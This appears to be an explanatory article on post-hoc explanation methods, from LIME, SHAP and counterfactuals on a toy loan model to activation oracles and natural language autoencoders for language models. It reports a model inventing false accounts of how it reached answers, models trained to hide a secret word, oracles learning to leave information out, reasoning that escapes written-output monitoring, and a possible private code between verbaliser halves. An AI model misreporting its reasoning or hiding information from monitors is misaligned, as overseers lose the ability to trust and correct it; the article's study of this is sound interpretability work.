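# Separate explanation systems as a means of making AI models transparent

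## What does it mean to explain one model with another system?

Many AI models turn an input into an output through so many interacting calculations that nobody can follow them by reading. One response is to leave the model (the target model) as it is and build a second system (the explainer) to explain its behaviour. An explainer may be a short formula fitted to the target model's answers, or a language model trained to describe in words what the target model computes internally. Its explanations are post-hoc if the target model has already finished training and the explanations do not change how it makes decisions. Researchers disagree about how much understanding such explanations give, partly because they differ on who is supposed to understand what.

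Suppose a bank uses a trained model to score loan applications. A woman applies, the model rates her a high risk, and a clerk tells her that the bank has refused the loan. An inspector later checks whether the bank's lending obeys the law. The applicant, the clerk and the inspector need to know different things about the model.

Zednik (2019) works through almost the same case in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. The clerk has to know what kind of value belongs in each field (income, date of birth, home address) and which output to pass on to the colleague who makes the decision. We might add that the colleague also needs to know when to doubt a score. The inspector has to check whether the system conforms to privacy rules, anti-discrimination law and policies against fraud, which concerns the whole set of applications more than any single one. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) suggest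 in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that people in the applicant's position mostly want to know whether the system is treating them fairly and what they could do differently next time.

An explanation has three main audiences. The clerk and the deciding colleague are operators, who use the model's outputs. The inspector is an auditor, who checks the model, and the applicant is an affected person. Zednik's list of roles also includes the engineers who build and repair the system. They need a different kind of explanation because they must find and change the parts of the model that cause an error.

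### Why a trained network is opaque

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Large networks have hundreds of billions of weighted connections between units. Engineers choose the arrangement of units, the training data and the learning procedure. The procedure then sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly to reduce the network's mistakes.

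The engineers can look up all the resulting numbers. For a small network, they could also work through the arithmetic and predict the answer to a new input. But Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that they still would not know why the network classifies an image correctly, or how much each unit contributed to the result. Individual weights may also be the wrong thing to look at because, as Zednik notes, many networks learn to represent abstract properties of their data, and these representations do not correspond neatly to single weights.

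Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that people outside the field are often surprised to learn that AI developers do not understand how their creations work. Research since then has not solved this problem. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into components that a person can interpret. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had substantially shifted its priorities towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within about eighteen months.

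Complexity is only one reason why a person may be unable to understand a model. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* separates three sources of opacity:

- Secrecy. The owner withholds the code or the model as a trade secret, as with COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.
- Lack of expertise. The information is available, but reading it takes technical training that most people do not have.
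- Complexity. The model is too large and too unlike human reasoning for anyone to follow, its developers included.

A loan applicant may face three obstacles to understanding a bank's model at once. The bank will not show her the model, she could not read it anyway, and the engineers could not tell her in ordinary terms what its numbers mean. Publishing the model would end the secrecy, and a plainer description might make up for her lack of expertise. Neither would help with a model that its own developers cannot follow, which is the problem most explainers address.

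### What "transparent" means

Transparency is the opposite of opacity, but writers on AI use the word in several incompatible ways. In policy documents it often refers to institutions, and Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* follows this usage. There, transparency covers how people designed and tested a system and how they govern it, while "interpretability" covers how the model itself works. A bank could be fully transparent in this sense, publishing its test results and its chain of responsibility, and the applicant would still not know why it refused her.

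Computer scientists often draw a different contrast. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates the question "how does the model work?" from "what else can the model tell me?", and uses "transparency" only for the first. A model can be transparent in this sense at three levels. The whole model is transparent if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Its parts are transparent if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp. The learning procedure is transparent if there are guarantees about training, such as a proof that it will always settle on one solution.

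Post-hoc explanations answer Lipton's other question. A diagnostic model that points to similar past patients can help a doctor without showing how it reached its diagnosis. People also explain their decisions all the time, though they meet none of the three conditions for transparency. In Lipton's terms, then, most of what an explainer offers is not transparency, although Lipton adds that the division is not absolute. Lipton also doubts that some kinds of model are transparent by nature, since a very long list of rules or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

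Creel divides knowledge of how a system works in another way. One can know the algorithm, meaning the rules that turn inputs into outputs, how the code realises that algorithm, or what happened in a particular run on particular hardware with particular data. Having one kind of knowledge does not guarantee having another. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey, for instance, knew which function they wanted to compute, but they found errors in the code only when they compared two software packages that were both supposed to compute it. Similarly, someone has to examine the run to discover that a cosmic ray has flipped a bit in the detector of a balloon-borne telescope, because reading the code cannot reveal it.

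Creel draws these distinctions because partial transparency can be enough for a given task. Suppose a doctor uses LIME, a widely used explainer, and gets a list of the three or four symptoms that counted most towards a diagnosis. The doctor has learned something about how the algorithm handled that one patient, but nothing about the code. A complete trace of the network's calculations would help the people who maintain the system, but not the doctor.

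Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that one can treat transparency either as a property of an AI system or as a matter of the situation of the people dealing with it. Zednik takes the second approach, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who holds that a system is opaque only relative to a person who, at a given time, does not know everything relevant about it. Under a closely related definition based on the philosophy of understanding, a model is transparent to a person if that person can understand it to a sufficient degree.

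Understanding in this sense requires both an explanation that includes information about causes and the ability to use that information, for instance to say what would have happened if the input had been different. A feeling of clarity is not enough. Understanding also comes in degrees. A neighbour who has heard about heat and drought partly understands why wildfires have become more frequent, but a climate scientist understands it far better.

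From here on, "transparent" has this last meaning, so a model is transparent if a given person can understand it well enough for a given purpose. The definition includes a purpose because "to a sufficient degree" means little without one. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been 4,000 higher. If that is true, she knows one thing she could change. The inspector learns almost nothing from the same statement about whether the model treats men and women alike. An explainer may well make the bank's model transparent to one of these people but not the other.

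### What an explainer has access to

Explainers differ in how they work, and much of the difference comes down to what information about the target model they can draw on.

At a minimum, an explanation system uses the model's inputs and outputs. A system that uses only these might make many copies of the applicant's file with small changes to her income, debts or other details, run each copy through the bank's model and record the scores. The system can use this record to produce several kinds of explanation. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the target model's outputs, either everywhere or only near one case. A feature attribution lists how much each input contributed to the output; LIME and methods based on Shapley values produce these. A counterfactual explanation, like the sentence about the applicant's income, states what change in the input would have changed the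 result. Because this approach only requires sending the model inputs and reading its outputs, it works on models of any design, including those that a supplier keeps on its own servers. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish between two models that produce the same outputs in different ways.

Other explainers read the target model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes an input. A verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent example from Anthropic. An explainer of this kind needs access to the inside of the model, which the developer has but an outside inspector may not.

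The choice between the two approaches has become more pressing for language models. Lindsey calls reading a model's outputs and written reasoning a "black-box" method, and inspecting its activations a "white-box" one. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere worry that black-box methods will catch fewer problems as models become able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026, is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models.

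A developer can also train the target model and the explainer together, so that the target model learns both to do its task and to be explainable. This can change how the target model decides, in which case the explanation is no longer post-hoc. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) describes a related approach without a separate explainer. Its training procedure adds a penalty meant to make the model's attention patterns easier for people to read. These patterns govern how much the model draws on each part of a text. The argument for this approach is that the patterns are part of the model's mechanism, whereas a post-hoc explanation would only approximate it.

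The term "joint training" can be misleading because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use it for training the two halves of the explainer together. One half turns activations into text, and the other turns that text back into activations. The target model only supplies the activations.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

An explainer's explanations can match the target model in two ways, whatever the explainer has access to. One is fidelity, which is how closely the explainer reproduces what the target model outputs or represents. If a simple formula gives the same result as the bank's model on 950 out of 1,000 applications, its fidelity on those applications is 95 per cent.

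An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the output. If a bank's model refused an applicant because of her postcode, an explanation that cites her income is unfaithful, even if income and postcode are so closely correlated that a formula based on income nearly always gives the same decision as the model.

In Creel's medical example, the short list of symptoms comes from a simple linear model that fits the diagnostic system's decisions about patients similar to the one being diagnosed. The diagnostic system itself never builds such a model or produces such a list, which is why some critics call explanations of this kind rationalisations.

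The research literature does not always keep the two words apart. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), for example, discusses a measure called infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that an explanation predicts when someone alters the input and the change that actually occurs. The paper treats a lower score as greater faithfulness, although the measure compares predicted and observed outputs.

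Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, call a model reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what the model relies on or computes. They argue that even perfect reliability and perfect faithfulness would not show that the model works the way the world does. For example, a bank's model might predict defaults very well, and an explainer might correctly identify that it relies on postcodes, even if living in a certain street doesn't make anyone less likely to repay.

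## How do explainers for scoring models and classifiers work?

Scoring models and classifiers turn each case, such as a loan application, a card payment or an image, into a number or a label. Most explainers for these models need only the model's inputs and outputs. The three most common methods are LIME, which fits a surrogate near one case; Shapley attribution, which divides a score among the features (separate inputs such as income or age); and counterfactual search. All three give local explanations, which concern a single output, whereas a global explanation covers the target model's behaviour on every input.

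A model small enough to check by hand makes it easier to see what each method does. Suppose the bank's model has only two features. It gives 40 points for a high income, 20 points for low debt and a further 30 points to anyone who has both. An applicant needs 70 points to get the loan, so there are four possible cases:

| Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 0 | Refused |
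| High | High | 40 | Refused |
| Low | Low | 20 | Refused |
| High | Low | 90 | Approved |

Our applicant has a low income and high debt, and scores 0. The extra 30 points are an interaction, an effect the two features have only in combination. This model is simple enough to understand without an explainer, so we can compare each explanation with the actual rules.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Their idea was that a model too complex for any simple formula may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. The method has five steps:

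1. Describe the case in terms that a person can read. For a text, these can be the presence or absence of each word, even if the target model itself converts words into long lists of numbers. For an image, they can be patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing some words at random, greying out some patches or changing some of the entries on a form.
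3. Send each copy to the target model and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear formula to the recorded outputs, with errors on heavily weighted copies counting most.

In symbols, the method looks for the formula *g* that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

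Here *x* is the original case, *f* is the target model, *z* is an altered copy and *z′* is the readable description of that copy. *D* measures how far the copy is from the original, and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. To keep the formula short, the original program first selects a fixed number of features and then fits coefficients to those alone, and these coefficients are the explanation.

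In one of the original demonstrations of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94 per cent of unseen posts, but the most important words for this prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. A developer could not have detected this problem from the accuracy figure, but would know what to fix after seeing the explanation.

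The bank example has only four possible inputs, so the altered copies can cover all of them. Suppose the analyst gives a weight of 1 to the applicant's own case, 0.5 to each of the two cases that differ from hers in one feature, and 0.25 to the case that differs in both. The best linear formula then starts at about −3.3 and adds 50 points for high income and 30 for low debt. It predicts scores of about −3.3, 46.7, 26.7 and 76.7 for the four cases in the table. Only the last is above 70, so the surrogate reproduces every decision of the bank's model.

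The surrogate still gets the model's rules wrong. It adds 50 points for a high income whatever the applicant's debt, while the bank's model adds 40 points if the debt is high and 70 if it is low. A linear formula in these two features can't express that difference.

If the analyst weights all four cases equally, the coefficients become 55 and 35. This second surrogate also reproduces all four decisions and leaves out the interaction. The bank's model has not changed, and nothing in it determines which weights are right.

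Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two other limits. First, the readable description may leave out what matters. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no list of image patches can explain why. Second, the target model may be so irregular, even for inputs close to the case being explained, that no linear formula fits it well. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

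They also thought that the weighting made LIME fairly robust to chance variation in the copies. However, *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) describes LIME as popular but unstable, because it generates the neighbourhood at random. Two runs on the same patient can therefore produce different lists of important symptoms.

### Shapley attribution

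Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. When Shapley values explain a model, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's score for the case and its score for a baseline. The analyst switches the features from their baseline values to the case's values one at a time and records how much the score changes with each switch. The change can depend on which features have already switched, so the analyst repeats the process for every possible order and averages each feature's changes.

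Suppose the baseline is a reference applicant with a high income and low debt who scores 90, while our applicant scores 0. If we switch our applicant's income to the baseline's value first, the score rises by 40, and switching debt then adds 50. If we switch debt first, the score rises by 20, and switching income then adds 70. Averaged over the two orders, income contributes 55 points and debt 35, which add up to the 90-point gap.

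The general formula for the contribution of feature *i* is:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, *S* is a group of features that have already switched, and *v(S)* is the score after they have switched. The expression in square brackets is how much the score changes when feature *i* switches too. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* switch before *i*. With two features there are two orders, so each fraction is one half.

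Researchers had already applied Shapley values to models when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the version known as SHAP. They showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature. They then proved that only the Shapley values combine this form with three properties:

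- Local accuracy. The constant and the contributions add up exactly to the target model's output.
- Missingness. A feature that is absent from the case gets a contribution of zero.
- Consistency. If the target model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution does not fall.

This proof is the main reason for preferring SHAP to LIME, but it applies only once the analyst has decided what it means for a feature to be absent. A scoring model needs a value for every input, so the analyst can't just leave out an applicant's income. Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over the values that the absent features might take. When every feature is absent, this gives the model's average output, which serves as the baseline. To make the averages easier to calculate, programs often treat the features as independent. They may then give the model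 combinations that rarely or never occur, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years of employment.

The choice of baseline can greatly change an explanation. If we compare our applicant with someone who has a high income and high debt, income accounts for the whole 40-point gap, because both people have high debt. If we compare her with the average applicant, and the four cases are equally common, the baseline is 37.5. Her low income then accounts for 23.75 points of the shortfall and her high debt for 13.75. Both are correct Shapley attributions, but a clerk who used the first would tell her that her debt had not lowered her score.

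Exact calculation soon requires too much computation, because the number of possible groups doubles with every added feature. Twenty features give more than a million groups. Kernel SHAP, which works on any model, therefore tries only a sample of them and fits a weighted linear formula to the results, much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make such a fit return Shapley values. These weights force the formula to match the target model exactly at the baseline and at the case itself. LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb and do not generally produce Shapley values. In the bank example, equal weights happen to yield the Shapley figures of 55 and 35, but with three or more features they can yield different figures.

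Faster versions exist for particular types of model. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. TreeSHAP calculates exact values for models built from decision trees. In a fraud-detection example, *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) puts the added delay at under 50 milliseconds.

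*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested how closely explainers approximate the importance of each feature, using an interpretable model for which the true importance was known. It compared the explainers' rankings of the features with the true ranking, on a scale where 1 means identical order. Kernel SHAP improved from 0.72 with 25 samples to 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and only about six of its top ten features were in the true top ten. More samples should reduce random error, so LIME was probably measuring something other than the importance that the test used as its standard.

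### Counterfactual search

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes counterfactual explanations, which tell people how a decision depends on facts about them without explaining the model's internal logic.

To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an input *x′* that makes the following sum small:

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

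The first part is small when the score is close to the desired score *y′*, and the second when *x′* is close to the original case *x*. The program raises *λ* step by step until the score is close enough to the target. The search resembles the training of a neural network, but it changes the input instead of the weights. Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points because a single run can get stuck and different runs can yield alternative suggestions for the same person.

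Other programs search differently. LORE, for example, uses a genetic algorithm to repeatedly vary and select candidate inputs, then extracts decision rules from the results.

A high income alone would bring our applicant to 40 points and low debt alone to 20. Neither is enough for the loan, but the two together would bring her to 90, so the counterfactual is that she would have got the loan with a high income and low debt. This shows her that improving only one feature would not help, which neither the surrogate nor the Shapley attribution made clear, but it does not show her that income counts for more than debt in the score.

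Only one case in the example passes, so the way the program measures distance doesn't affect the answer. If the pass mark were 20, either a rise in income or a cut in debt would be enough, and the answer would depend on which one the bank treats as the smaller change.

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure can matter, using a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, admission test score and race. They asked what would have to be different for each student to get an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the program mostly changed the earlier grades, because these vary over a much narrower range than test scores and even a drastic change in them counted as small. It raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, far above the top of the scale. When the researchers instead used absolute differences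 and measured each one relative to how much that feature varies among students, the same student kept the 2.7 average and needed a test score of 34.9 instead of 18.3.

The suggested changes for the two black students in their table included being white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. The suggestions for the white students did not mention race, although the same network scored them. The absence of a feature from a counterfactual is therefore not evidence that the feature had no effect.

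Even a correct counterfactual can be poor advice. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with 4,000 dollars in her account whose bank refuses her application and tells her to increase the balance to 14,000. She saves 5,000 a year and applies again two years later, when she is 34 and her income may also have changed. The counterfactual held everything except her balance constant, so it does not guarantee that the model will now accept her. With some models, a balance above 14,000 could even lead to another refusal.

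Günther and colleagues want providers to state the conditions under which a suggestion holds. For a decision tree trained on German credit data, they found that the advice to build up savings of 100 marks was valid only if the applicant did not also open a current account. An applicant could easily open one without suspecting that it mattered.

Counterfactuals have also worked better for tabular data than for images. The nearest image that gets a different label often lies slightly outside the range of real images, and in 2017 Wachter and colleagues thought the method needed more research before anyone could rely on it for images.

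### Global surrogates

An analyst can also fit a surrogate to all of a model's behaviour. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. The analyst runs the target model on many cases and trains the tree to reproduce the model's outputs, a technique that goes back at least to work by Craven and Shavlik in 1996. In the fraud-detection example above, such a tree gives if-then rules for when the target model blocks a payment. RuleFit, another global method, combines rules from many trees with a linear formula.

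For the bank's model, a tree with two checks is enough. The tree checks income first and refuses the loan if the applicant's income is not high. Otherwise, it checks her debt and approves the loan only if her debt is low. This tree matches every decision of the bank's model and, unlike the linear surrogates, shows that an applicant needs both high income and low debt. But a tree that checked debt first would do equally well, so we can't learn anything about the bank's model from the order of the checks.

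For a real model with hundreds of features, a tree short enough to read will get some cases wrong, and a tree that gets nearly all of them right may be too long to read. Ribeiro and colleagues gave this difficulty as a reason for explaining complex models one prediction at a time. Both trees and local surrogates also raise the philosophical question of whether imitating a model's outputs explains them at all.

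### Why the answers differ

The methods gave different results for the same applicant and the same model:

| Method | Question | Result | Choices that can affect the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local surrogate | Which linear formula best fits the scores around her case? | Income 50, debt 30 | Weights, altered copies, type of formula |
| Shapley attribution | What is each feature's average share of the gap between her score and a baseline? | Income 55, debt 35 | Baseline, treatment of absent features |
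| Counterfactual search | What is the smallest change that would get her the loan? | Both must change | Distance, desired result |
| Global surrogate | Which short set of rules matches all the decisions? | Approve only if income is high and debt is low | Type and size of surrogate |

All of these results are calculated correctly. The two sets of numbers differ only in how they count the 30 points that an applicant gets for having both a high income and low debt. Shapley attribution gives half of them to each feature, which turns 40 and 20 into 55 and 35. The first surrogate in effect adds a third of them to each coefficient, which makes 50 and 30. If the analyst gave almost all the weight to the applicant's own case and its two nearest neighbours, the coefficients would approach 40 and 20. The model awards those 30 points for the combination, so nothing in the model determines how many of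 them belong to income.

Attributions also depend on which output the analyst explains. Those so far explain the score. If we instead explain the decision, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, each feature changes the result only when the other has already switched, so each has a Shapley contribution of one half. Income therefore counted for more than debt in the applicant's score, but the two counted equally in the bank's decision.

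An attribution is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the output it explains and the baseline or weights used. Two analysts who both use SHAP correctly can report different figures for the same refusal, which is a problem if one works for the bank and the other for an inspector.

These differences also mean that a method can suit one audience better than another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends counterfactuals for affected people but warns that they also show people how to game the model. It assigns SHAP's global summaries to auditors and lists LIME's explanations of single decisions as a tool for developers and people who rule on disputed cases. In the bank example, a counterfactual seems right for the applicant, who most needs to know that she must change both features.

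### Which methods people use

The original papers on LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search date from 2016 and 2017, but the methods are still in use. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) calls SHAP and LIME the two most widely adopted post-hoc techniques. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) tests LIME and Kernel SHAP, partly because they are so common, and describes DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, lists SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as the post-hoc techniques for models too complex to interpret directly.

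Banks and insurers favour attribution. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that, in a survey of 118 firms, 81 per cent of those using AI used an explainability method. Feature importance, a general ranking of the inputs, was the most common at 72 per cent, followed by Shapley values at 64 per cent. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, at 32 per cent of all uses. Such models usually consist of many small decision trees, for which TreeSHAP can compute exact Shapley values.

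*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc methods, most of them academics. About 71 per cent had used feature attribution, in 16 varieties, and about 26 per cent had used counterfactuals. The sample is too small to show how common each method is in general. Just over half had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47 per cent because it was popular. Only 29 per cent mentioned rigorous research behind it, and about a quarter had been unsure how to choose the method's parameters.

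## How do explainers put a language model's internal states into words?

The bank's model is fairly easy to imitate with a surrogate because it has a fixed set of inputs and gives one number. A large language model takes in any text and replies with text of any length. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on everything that came before. LIME could list the words of a prompt that made the next token more likely. But a reply of 300 tokens would need 300 such lists, and no short formula or decision tree could imitate the model on every prompt.

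Asking a model about its own behaviour is not a reliable substitute for using a separate explainer. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The researchers asked it for prime numbers such as the 9,973rd and confirmed that it had not memorised them. They then put each answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut", and the model gave the right number. When they asked whether it had used any shortcuts, it tended to describe made-up mathematical tricks.

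The model's activations are another source of information. For every token, each layer computes an activation, which is a list of numbers (4,096 in this Llama model), and passes it to the next layer. Later layers work only from what earlier layers pass on, so any information from the prompt that affects the reply must be somewhere in these lists. However, there is no reference for looking up what a given list means.

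Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect one property from an activation, such as whether a text is positive or negative, but they must choose the property in advance. An early attempt to describe internal states in words, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, though most of the labels scored poorly. More recent explainers are language models that take the activations themselves as input.

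### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers written questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning (further training) a copy of the target model. An oracle works in four steps:

1. The target model processes a text, and a program records its activations at one layer.
2. The program writes a prompt for the oracle, with one placeholder token for each recorded activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
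3. The oracle starts to process this prompt. After its second layer, the program adds each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle's remaining layers process the result, and the oracle writes an answer.

The third step uses this formula:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here *v* is the recorded activation, *h* is what the oracle had computed at the placeholder, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The formula scales *v* to the length of *h* without changing the direction of *v*. Activations from different layers can differ greatly in size, and this step puts them on the same scale.

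Each training step compares the oracle's answer with a correct one, so training needs questions with known answers. Nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions attached. Karvonen and colleagues therefore took their answers from the texts that had produced the activations. They used about a million examples of three kinds:

- Instructions to the target model. The target has instructions to adopt a certain personality or obey some restriction, and the oracle has to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
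- Yes-or-no questions. These come from seven existing datasets and ask, for example, whether a statement is true.
- Nearby text. The oracle receives up to 20 activations in a row and has to reproduce up to 20 of the tokens that came before or after them. Any text can supply such examples, so there is no limit to their number.

Training took 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours on a newer chip for one with 70 billion.

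An auditor wants answers that nobody knows yet, so an oracle is useful only if its training carries over to new questions. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had never received activations from such a model. It named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle was still wrong in most cases, and it had not been trained to express doubt.

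Taking the answers from the text also lets an oracle learn to reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and then answer from that reconstruction. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this problem text inversion. An auditor who already has the transcript learns nothing new from such an answer.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to prevent this by changing the questions. They had another language model split a passage of the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the activations of that part. Replacing the old conversational questions with these raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, the largest gain from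 any single change they made.

Training can also teach an oracle to omit information. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a secret word, expecting the oracles to specialise in finding it. In one set of tests, an oracle trained on the ordinary model named the word 94 per cent of the time, while oracles trained on models with the same secret named it only 35 per cent of the time. Simple probes could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had received the information but left it out of its answer.

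### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a way to train a verbaliser mostly without known answers. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and rebuilds the input from that code. In their natural language autoencoder, the input is an activation and the code is English text.

The method uses three copies of the same language model. The first, the target model, stays unchanged. The second, the verbaliser, is prompted to describe an activation in four or five short pieces of text. A program inserts the activation into the prompt where the numbers for a word would normally go. The third, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. Its task is to reproduce the original activation from the description alone.

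Training tries to make the average squared error as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\bigr\|^2$$

In this formula, *h* is the original activation, *z* is the verbaliser's description of it, and AR(*z*) is the activation the reconstructor produces from that description. 𝔼 stands for an average over many activations and descriptions. If an activation had only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reconstructor produced 0.8 and 0.6, the squared error would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

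An error is hard to judge without knowing how much the activations vary in the first place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

The denominator is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the description and always gives the average activation, *h̄*. If this error is 0.50 and the trained system's error is 0.15, the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the descriptions did not help. The fraction measures fidelity, since it compares one list of numbers with another. Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that it does not check any of the claims in the description.

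Training has two stages. An unmodified copy of the target model produces nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, because it has never had such an input. The first stage, or warm start, therefore uses summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read snippets of text that broke off at a random point and listed the features a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explained about 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations.

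Claude had access only to the text, not the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what the activations contained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different outputs and training makes the more successful ones more likely. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. A description earns a higher reward when the rebuilt activation has a smaller error. The reconstructor is trained in the ordinary way to reduce that error. The verbaliser needs trial and error because its output consists of separate words, and a training program can't adjust a word by a small amount as it can a number. After this stage, the fraction of variance explained reached 0.6 to 0.8.

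### What a description looks like

In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The researchers took the activation at the line break, before the model began the second line. The verbaliser's description included "likely completing a joke or rhyme about a rabbit". The prompt did not mention a rabbit, but the model then ended the couplet with one.

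The same description also quoted a sentence about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such sentence. Such confabulations are common enough that Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the descriptions for their themes rather than relying on single claims.

The verbaliser produced all this without being asked a question. That is an advantage over an oracle, because auditors often start with only a vague idea of why a model misbehaved and don't know what to ask. A question can also suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks an oracle whether the target model took a user to be Russian, the oracle may guess that it did.

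### What the training rewards

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training objective doesn't require a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation, so the two halves could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the fraction of variance explained kept rising. The verbaliser could also repeat the target's input word for word, which would make reconstruction easy.

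Several features of the method make these outcomes less likely. The warm start gives the verbaliser a readable style, and a penalty during reinforcement learning helps keep it close to that style. Each description must also stay under 500 tokens, which is too short to copy out a long text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a private code, although they think enough training would probably produce one.

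A readable description can earn a high reward even when it is wrong. Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, gives an example in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The target model was reading a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description was about Sarah giving away marbles. In a separate test, Chalnev rebuilt activations from their descriptions and compared each one with 1,000 originals. The closest match was the correct original in 95.7 per cent of cases. A description can evidently be specific enough to identify an activation while getting the people and objects wrong.

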